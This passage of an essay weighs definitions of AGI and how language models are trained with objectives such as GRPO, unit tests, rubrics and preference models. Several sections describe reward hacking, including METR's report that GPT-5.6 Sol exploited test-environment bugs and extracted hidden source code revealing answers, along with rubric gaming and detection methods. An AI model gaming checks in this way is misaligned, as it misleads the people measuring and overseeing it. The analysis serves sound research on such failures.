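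It is less clear that people mean this by intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right. If Felix could do everything Nora can, including learning new law as fast, most of us would hesitate to call him less intelligent because of the way he was trained. Chollet wanted a definition that would guide research, and does not claim to have found the one true definition. At the time, he thought AI researchers were focusing too much on beating champions at games.

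### Doing the work

Many people in the industry care more about what a system can do than how it learns. They commonly define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more exact version when it surveyed experts about when AGI would arrive. Under that definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

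The definition sets a high bar. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that someone had met it. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The definition does not mention training data, and its limit on cost applies only to running Felix, not to training him, so his twenty million cases don't affect whether he qualifies.

A business might not mind how much data went into training either, since developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes the laboratories as betting that the usual tasks of accountants and analysts are common enough for developers to train models on them in advance.

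Under this definition, premise 3 becomes a factual claim about jobs. If 8% of an accountant's tasks involve unclear goals or rules without precedent, a system could fail all of them and still pass, since it needs only 90%. But it has to pass in every occupation, and a campaign manager may spend well over a tenth of her time on problems that no earlier campaign had. If even one such occupation exists, a system that cannot handle unclear goals and scarce data is not AGI. Patel thinks some jobs involve such problems every day, including software engineering, which people expect AI to take over first.

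If the law changes and Felix cannot work out the new rules himself, his developers could retrain him on a million examples and sell the updated version. The customer would again have a system that does the job, although the developers would have done the adapting. This might be good enough for changes that come once a year, but it would not work for a campaign in which the situation changes every day.

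Some people who define AGI by performance also include learning. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI in 2023 in which a general system can also do "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected that these levels had only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and proposed five. A system at their top level can do every human cognitive task, which comes close to defining general intelligence by the human mind.

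### Matching the human mind

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because, as he says in Hassabis and Manyika, the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition tied to people cannot be general. The objection has some merit. Chollet notes that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest, presumably because our ancestors needed only the first skill. But he argues that no mind can handle every conceivable task, just as a fit person could not survive on Venus. Any measure must therefore pick a range of tasks, he says, and the human range is the one we can assess. For premise 3, at least, the human range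 seems right, because the sceptic starts from the fact that people cope with failing restaurants. It would be odd to reply that some other mind might be general without being able to do this.

Hassabis proposes a test in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He also asks whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than just play Go well. Early in 2026 he said no system could yet pass the 1910 test. The Erdős problems that language models have since solved do not settle the matter, because a mathematician had already posed them. Hassabis thinks finding the right question is the hardest part of science, so by his account premise 3 holds for goals.

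A system with all our abilities must also be able to learn a new game or a new tax rule from very little data, because people can. But Hassabis does not require the system to have acquired its abilities from as little data as we did. The 1910 test limits which data developers may use, but not how much.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a more exact comparison with people, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

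GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Better systems have appeared since. Between the two models, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means keeping new information from recent experience.

In one of the sample tasks for memory storage, the user asks for a balance sheet to match "the new standard discussed this week", without repeating the standard. Suppose somebody explains the new tax law to Nora and Felix on Monday and brings them a return on Thursday. Nora applies the law. If Felix has the same weakness as GPT-5, he has forgotten it by then, however well he applied it on Monday. He would fall short of AGI because he cannot keep what he learns, not because of the twenty million cases.

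*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strong abilities hide a serious weakness. A system with a zero for memory storage and perfect marks on everything else would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. The objection affects how we should read scores below 100%, but not which systems qualify as AGI, since no system can reach 100% with a zero in any ability.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter raised a deeper worry about human tests. Such tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not a collection of special methods for answering common test questions, which is safe for people but not for computers. If developers trained Felix on millions of questions like those in the test, a high score would be weaker evidence of his other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by specifying abilities rather than a fixed list of questions, so examiners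 can keep writing new ones.

Their scoring barely tests whether a system can handle unclear goals. Most of the sample tasks come with exact instructions. One exception is a card-sorting test in which the subject has to infer an unstated rule, but even there the subject is told "right" or "wrong" after each try. The test is worth 1%, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A system that waits for instructions might therefore pass, although the owner of a failing restaurant needs someone who can decide what to do.

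### Which definition the sceptic needs

A sceptic can defend the data part of premise 3 by adopting Chollet's definition. But the conclusion is then only that language models learn inefficiently, which is compatible with their doing every job that people do. To conclude that some work will remain beyond them, the sceptic needs a definition based on performance or human abilities. Under those definitions, the amount of data a system needed in training doesn't count against it, but needing too much data for a new task once it is in use does.

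The table gives the answer for each account. The first two accounts are scales without a pass mark, so a weakness can lower a system's score but cannot disqualify the system.

| Account | Vast data in training | Much data for each new task in use | Need for a clear objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No effect | Lowers the score, because slow learners miss rewards | No effect, since every environment supplies a reward |
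| Chollet | Lowers the score if the data bear on the task | Lowers the score | Lowers the score only if the chosen tasks withhold feedback |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Does not rule a system out | Rules it out if it fails more than 10% of the tasks in any occupation | Rules it out on the same condition |
| Hassabis | Does not rule a system out | Rules it out, since people can learn from little | Rules it out, since people find their own questions |
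| Hendrycks and colleagues | Does not rule a system out | Rules it out if it cannot learn and keep new information as an educated adult does | Mostly does not rule it out, since most tasks come with instructions |

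## What makes an objective well specified

The well-specified objective in premise 2 must be computable for any attempt and faithful, meaning that its scores rank attempts as people want. Reinforcement learning also requires a replayable task, which a model can try many times under the same conditions.

### Five objectives

Next-token loss, the pretraining objective, is computable for any text, and it is replayable because developers can show the model the same text again. But it isn't faithful, because people want a model to do more than continue web pages well. If a student wrote on a forum that 17 × 24 is 418, a model gets a lower loss on that page for predicting 418 than for predicting 408, the right answer.

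A separate model of human preferences can score answers that no simple rule can check. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each labelled to show which is better, so that it gives the better answer a higher score. For the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs, judged by one of its earlier models instead of people. The resulting scores are computable and replayable, but only roughly faithful. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not want.

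Unit tests are small programs that check whether another program behaves as it should. Developers can run them on any attempt and copy a software project as many times as they like. The tests are faithful to the extent that they cover what people want from the program.

A proof checker such as Lean does better still, provided that the formal statement is the one that mathematicians care about.

As an objective, winning an election is the opposite of next-token loss. It is the most faithful of the five because the result ranks campaigns just as a candidate would. But a result exists only for the campaign that took place, and no computer can work out how many votes a different campaign would have won, so elections are hard to train on even though the goal is completely clear.

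| Objective | Computable for any attempt | Faithful to what people want | Replayable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Yes | No, it rewards matching what somebody wrote | Yes |
| Model of human preferences | Yes | Roughly, and less so with long training | Yes |
| Unit tests | Yes | As far as the tests cover what people want | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Yes |
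| Winning an election | No, only for the campaign that took place | Yes | No |

### Why predicting text worked

Predicting text did the most to create language models, even though it is the least faithful of these objectives, partly because it often takes the same knowledge as doing something useful. Most people who write "17 × 24 =" go on to write 408, so a model that can multiply will usually predict the next token better than one that can't. The network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves is a small example of this.

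A pretrained model can continue a text in many ways, some of them excellent, and developers then only have to make the excellent ones more likely. DeepSeek had pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones. The company trained a version called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, without first training it on worked examples of how to reason. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting score shows that the model could already solve some of these problems before reinforcement learning began.

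Pretraining therefore counts against premise 2's claim about objectives. Its objective does not rank attempts as people want, so it is not well specified by the definition above, yet the largest stage of training succeeded with it. A sceptic could still say, correctly, that language models need a computable objective, but that is a much weaker claim, because any record of events, such as a failing restaurant's accounts, gives a learner something to predict. Premise 2's claim about data still holds, because pretraining did need an enormous amount of text.

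The sceptic can also reply that models became very good at mathematics and programming only after developers added better objectives. This is a fair reply, and its strength depends on what those objectives contributed.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says that predicting text gives language models no goal at all, whereas the sceptic says that they depend too much on a clear objective. In an interview with Patel, Sutton argued that an agent with a goal tries to affect the world, but a prediction has no effect on the text that comes next. If a model predicts that the capital of France is Rome, the passage still continues with "Paris". Sutton thinks that without a goal, nothing makes one output right and another wrong.

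Whether Sutton is right about this depends on what we count as a goal. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, guessing the number of heads has no effect on the coins, but they still treat the game as a proper test of an agent because right guesses earn money. A model that is penalized for poor predictions is in much the same position. Sutton could accept this and still say that an agent that only made predictions would learn little about getting things done, which seems plausible.

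Karpathy concedes more to Sutton. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he thinks language models are a different type of intelligence from animals because they learn by imitating what people have written. But he points out that animals don't learn everything by pursuing goals either, since evolution gives them a great deal before birth. He would welcome a single algorithm that could learn everything for itself, but he isn't sure one exists.

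Reinforcement learning is a more direct reply, because in that stage the model's outputs do have consequences. A program it writes passes or fails its tests, and the weights change accordingly. Sutton's complaint is therefore stronger against a model that has only been pretrained than against the models now in use. It still has some force against the models in use, because people chose their goals and their weights normally stop changing after deployment.

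If Sutton is right that pretraining involves no goal, then models acquired most of their knowledge without one, and it is hard for a sceptic to also argue that all their successes depended on a clear objective.

### One step of reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many later methods build on. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 3^50. The model writes eight separate solutions, and a checker compares each final answer with the known one, 9. Two solutions are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0.

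GRPO then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits how much one step can change the probabilities and pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself.

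Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a solution gets the same value. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too, and may need many more problems to remove it. Correct solutions also count for more when they are rare. If one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets +0.38.

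If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the checker on this problem. The same happens if all eight are right. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. It would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the first example, but the advantages would still all be 0 if all eight solutions were wrong.

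So a checker helps only on problems the model already sometimes solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will, and developers will use nearly all the computing power for that problem on attempts that teach the model nothing.

### Problems out of reach

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, tested this on a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The model failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts at each. After 1,200 steps of GRPO training on all 2,000 problems, it still failed more than 75% of those 147 in all eight attempts at each.

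As hints, Zhu and Han showed the small model only the opening steps of solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Without hints, the small model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts. With the first quarter of the steps, it solved 34.0%, and with the first half, 53.6%. Because some attempts now succeeded, GRPO had differences in reward to learn from. Zhu and Han trained the model on 128 of these problems while gradually withdrawing the hints, and it then averaged 47.3% across nine benchmarks. The same model averaged 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems.

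Both cases used the same method to check answers. Only the model's chance of success changed, and it took a stronger model to raise it. The developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use, which is one reason they pay human experts for so many examples.

Researchers have found the same problem in other models. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on training with 64,000 problems, many of which went unsolved for long stretches, especially by a weaker model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems, each of which a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The scores no longer guided the training, and the main remaining influence was the pull towards the earlier version of the model.

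Even a perfect proof checker is of no use to a model that never finds a proof. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and how well a model performs relative to one trained by another method. The correlation alone doesn't show that the failures hold a model back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway. Still, developers act as if training on such problems is a waste. DAPO removes problems without a successful attempt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to formal theorem proving, updates the model only on attempts with a nonzero advantage, which excludes problems where every attempt fails.

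A model that fails every attempt at a problem may suddenly begin to solve it as it learns from other problems. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that when a model was close to solving a problem, it tended to be more uncertain about the opening tokens of its failed attempts. They changed GRPO to penalize failures with uncertain openings more heavily, on the theory that the model could more easily change course in those cases. As a result, the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10 percentage points.

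So "nothing is learned" is true of standard GRPO, but not of every method. However, the extra information came from the model's own uncertainty, and the checker still gave every failure the same score.

Partial credit can also help. If a program that passes three tests out of ten scores 0.3, then eight failed programs may get eight different scores, and the model can learn from the differences. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that one feature that makes a task easy to train on is a score that ranks many solutions by quality, though he notes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong. But with partial credit, a model may learn to pass three easy tests by a method that could never pass the other seven.

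### When the checker is wrong

A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check can produce, and the check can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Three experts reviewed each task before the set came out in 2024.

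In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4%. This rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500, or roughly 16%, were faulty.

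In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, for instance, was to make a diagram-drawing program read the type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution would fail if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description included only a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked the repair of three.

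A model can pass an unfair test if it has already learned what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had such a parameter, so it passed partly through memorized project history, which the task was not meant to measure.

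OpenAI told other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew this advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set.

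Mistakes like these are worse in training than in a benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scoring mistake only adds noise when the answers are fixed, whereas a systematic mistake in training gives the model an incentive to produce the answers it wrongly rewards. The paper is about rubrics, the lists of criteria that developers use to score answers with no single correct form, but the point applies to any score.

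Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight programs, six are real attempts that fail, while the other two recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs without computing them. If the tests don't catch this, each of the two cheating programs gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct solution would. Training then makes the trick more common, but only after the model has produced it by chance at least once.

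R1-Zero had a milder version of the problem. Its training rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Its solutions often mixed languages, especially Chinese and English, and were often hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made solutions more readable but slightly less accurate.

### What cheating does to a measurement

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.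 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. Each figure is also uncertain, with a range of 5 to 40 hours under the usual method, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the model's own tendencies may not be the only cause.

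This suggests that premise 2 is too strong. The audits covered benchmarks, and developers rarely publish the tasks they train on. But developers draw on similar open-source projects for training, so their own tests probably have such flaws too. If so, models became strong programmers with objectives that were right only most of the time. A sceptic should then say that an objective has to be right often enough, and accept that this standard may rise as models get better at finding the objective's mistakes.

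### Tasks that nobody can replay

Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build a training environment. Patel disagrees in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He considers this as important as being able to check the result.

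GRPO shows why it matters that a task can be replayed. It calculates an attempt's advantage by comparing its score with the scores of other attempts at the same task under the same conditions. If a group contains only one attempt, that attempt's score is the mean, so its advantage is 0 whether it succeeds or fails. A campaign gets one attempt at an election. A developer could treat eight campaigns in different places as a group, but if two of them won, a poor campaign that won a safe seat would get an advantage of +1.73, while a brilliant one that lost a hopeless seat would get −0.58.

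An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does not need a group. It trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do, and judges an attempt partly against that estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that learning to make this estimate is especially difficult when the only reward comes at the end. PPO can therefore learn from a single campaign, but it probably won't help much unless the second network has already been trained on the results of many others.

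Patel's main evidence is the slow progress in computer use, which he partly blames on the difficulty of practising on real websites. Developers can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, but for now this takes a lot of labour.

Patel also gives two other reasons for the slow progress in computer use. Models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and video fills up the space available in a session far faster. Any of the three reasons could explain the lag, so it doesn't by itself show that being able to replay a task matters as much as being able to check it. A better test would be to give one copy of a model realistic websites to practise on, give another copy more visual data, and compare how much each improves. Patel expects rapid progress once models can write faithful copies of applications for themselves, so rapid progress alone would not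 count against him, but equally rapid progress without such copies would.

Patel also mentions starting a business, winning court cases and trading in financial markets. Developers could try to make these tasks replayable by simulating them, but this might make the objective less faithful. A model trained on a million simulated elections might learn to win votes in ways that would not work on real people. A model of human preferences has the same weakness, because it replaces human judges, who could not be consulted millions of times. A trading model can practise repeatedly on recorded prices, but those prices do not react to its orders, as real prices would if the orders were large.

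A copy of a website is much safer than any of these. A website is itself a program, so developers can check whether the copy responds to each click as the original does, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated electorate.

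## Training on tasks that have no checkable answer

Many tasks people give language models have no checkable answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended writing, such as stories, advice and explanations. If developers could train models on this work as effectively as they train them on mathematics, premise 2's claim about objectives would be out of date.

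Developers have tried scoring open-ended answers with a model of human preferences, a written list of criteria, or the trained model's own confidence. They have also trained models only on checkable tasks, hoping the skills would carry over to open-ended ones.

### Models of human preferences

A model of human preferences, or preference model, turns the gap between its scores for two answers into a probability that people will prefer the first:

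P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 0.73. Training raises the probability assigned to the choices people actually made, and developers can then use the scores as rewards.

In 2024 remarks that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy gave two reasons to distrust these rewards. The scores measure what looks good to people, which may differ from solving the problem. And developers can't run the training for long, because the model soon learns to game the scores. Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues had measured the gaming problem in 2023. They trained against one preference model and checked the results with a second, which served as the true standard. Past a certain point,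 more training lowered the score from the second model.

In a recent example, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *QUBRIC*) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights against a publicly released preference model. The Qwen model's replies grew so long that they exceeded the tests' length limits, and its score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality, fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought that score back to 71.4, but the score for creative writing was still only 42.3, down from 51.6 before training. The model did get better at following instructions in conversation. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they may not have found the best settings for this one.

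The people who supply the preferences also limit what the model can learn. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that non-expert raters cannot certify expert quality. For example, someone who has never drafted a contract may choose the more fluent of two drafts and miss the clause that makes it worthless.

### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric works like the marking scheme for an essay. In their survey of the method, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that the criteria should be explicit and that a judge should be able to check each one independently. The judge is usually another language model.

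Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the judge's decisions into a reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a woman writes that her 70-year-old father's left arm went weak for ten minutes this morning, and asks whether he can wait until next week to see his doctor. The rubrics in the study had 7 to 20 criteria, but a shorter one shows how the scoring works.

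| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care today (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that a short attack like this can come before a stroke (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists other signs of a stroke (optional) | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids treating his recovery as proof that he is safe (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

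Answer B fails only the criterion that could save the man's life, and still gets a reward of 0.66. If the average reward in its group of answers is lower than that, GRPO will make answers like B more likely. Raising the first weight to 5 would cut B's reward to 0.28, but somebody has to notice that the weight is too low. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how much each criterion matters.

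The formula also covers a unit test or a known answer, which counts as a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics therefore extend training on checkable answers to tasks where a good answer has several parts that a program cannot recognise.

### What rubric training achieved

For the main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 medical prompts. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. In science, the gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

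GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the answers on HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have known answers.

Another of their experiments shows how much the rubric's source matters. They trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 23.9% when trained with direct marks, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote with one, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. So a language model could write rubrics about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from.

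Zhang and colleagues found that how well a rubric works also depends on the question. A prompt like "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any rubric to cover, so the criteria become vague and a judge cannot apply them consistently. Simply asking a model to make the question more specific can make things worse, because the new question may refer to a guideline that doesn't exist. No answer can then get the guideline's contents right, so every attempt fails and GRPO gets no training signal.

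The QUBRIC method starts with four other models' answers to a question. It picks out one or two key points from them and rewrites the question as a realistic scenario that a person could solve only by reasoning to those points. A model then writes the rubric by comparing a stronger model's answer with one from the model in training. QUBRIC keeps only the questions on which the model in training has a pass rate between 20% and 50%.

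Rubric training on the original questions lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 68.6. Training on the rewritten questions raised it from 71.0 to 76.5, and raised the creative writing score from 51.6 to 58.9. The model became slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions. This is a success on open-ended work, but it is hard to use against premise 2, because QUBRIC works by giving an open question a definite core answer, which makes the task better specified.

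### How models game a rubric

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with medical rubrics and a strong judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model, before this training. They rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model had learned to include everything in the rubrics, but its answers could become less accurate, relevant or concise.

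The judge's biases are another weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus bias and random noise. A bias that adds the same amount to every score does no harm in GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group of answers. But if the judge adds more to long answers, or to answers that include a claim to be correct, the model can raise its reward without giving better answers.

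*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect reward gaming. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably gaming its rewards, because a fixed bias in either judge would not make the scores diverge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the method does not measure true quality. *RubricArmor* explains one remedy for reward gaming, which is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice.

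Motwani and colleagues add the criteria in stages instead. A model writes several stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. In a group of eight, a story that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7. Training begins with a single criterion, such as originality, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. By the time the model has found a way to game one criterion, the reward depends mostly on another.

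They tried this on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. With a fixed rubric, the model stopped improving after a few hundred steps, and a stronger model preferred its stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. With the staged rubric, it was still improving after 1,000 steps, and the stronger model preferred its stories in 73.9% of comparisons. Human readers preferred them in 70.5%.

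The human result is good evidence that training can improve a skill nobody can check automatically. The training also required no stronger judge and no new human annotations. But the comparison was with a small model's own earlier work, so it doesn't show whether the stories were good by the standards of published fiction. The method also needs somebody or something to supply its list of criteria.

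### Rewards from the model's own confidence

A model can also supply its own rewards, without an answer key. In one method, it answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one scores 1. In another, an answer scores higher the more confident the model was in its tokens.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically that such rewards strengthen preferences the model already has. Take the last digit of 3^50, which is 9. Suppose 40% of the model's solutions say 7, 25% say 9, and the rest give other digits. The majority vote rewards 7. If p is the share of solutions with the majority answer, one full round of training would change it to

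p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the pull towards the model's previous version. With β = 1, the share that say 7 rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Over the same three rounds, the share that say 9 falls from 25% to 3%. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but the direction is the same. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more common.

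They call this sharpening. If a model's most common answer is usually right, sharpening makes the model more accurate, since it stops giving its less common wrong answers. But if the most common answer is wrong, the model becomes more consistently wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from the reward.

They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority and the other for matching the true answers. They tested both on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At first, the copy that learned from the majority did as well as the other, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

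He and colleagues tested five such rewards and varied four training settings. With nearly every combination, the model eventually got worse, and even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

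They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Yet in another test, training on single problems that the model mostly got wrong taught it to solve two other problems. Its preferences on those two were mostly right, so strengthening them helped. Small sets of problems can therefore be safe to use, and He and colleagues recommend this kind of training for adapting a model to a narrow task.

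For long training runs, they expect more from external rewards, which do not depend on the model's own confidence. These can come from existing text, where a prediction can be checked against the next passage, or from a compiler or proof checker, which remains as accurate as the model improves. But all of these rewards are computable objectives, and compilers and proof checkers are the standard examples of what the sceptic says language models need.

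Majority voting is also of little use for the tasks that motivated the search for new rewards, because a thousand essays about a failing restaurant will not share a final answer the way a thousand solutions to an equation may. The frozen judge that Motwani and colleagues used avoids this problem by comparing stories on a stated criterion. It helps because a model can often recognise a better story than it usually writes. When they let a model choose the best of several of its own stories, a stronger judge agreed that the chosen stories were better than the model's average ones. Their method therefore draws out knowledge that the model must already have but does not normally use in writing.

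### Whether skill spreads from checkable tasks

Developers would not need a way to score legal advice if practice in mathematics made models better at it. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, thinks language models generalise poorly. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, an interview for Fortune, Eva Roytburg (2026) reports his view that progress has been fastest where results are easy to check, and that everything harder to verify is "still stuck". He says models lack the research taste to propose good experiments or recognise important results.

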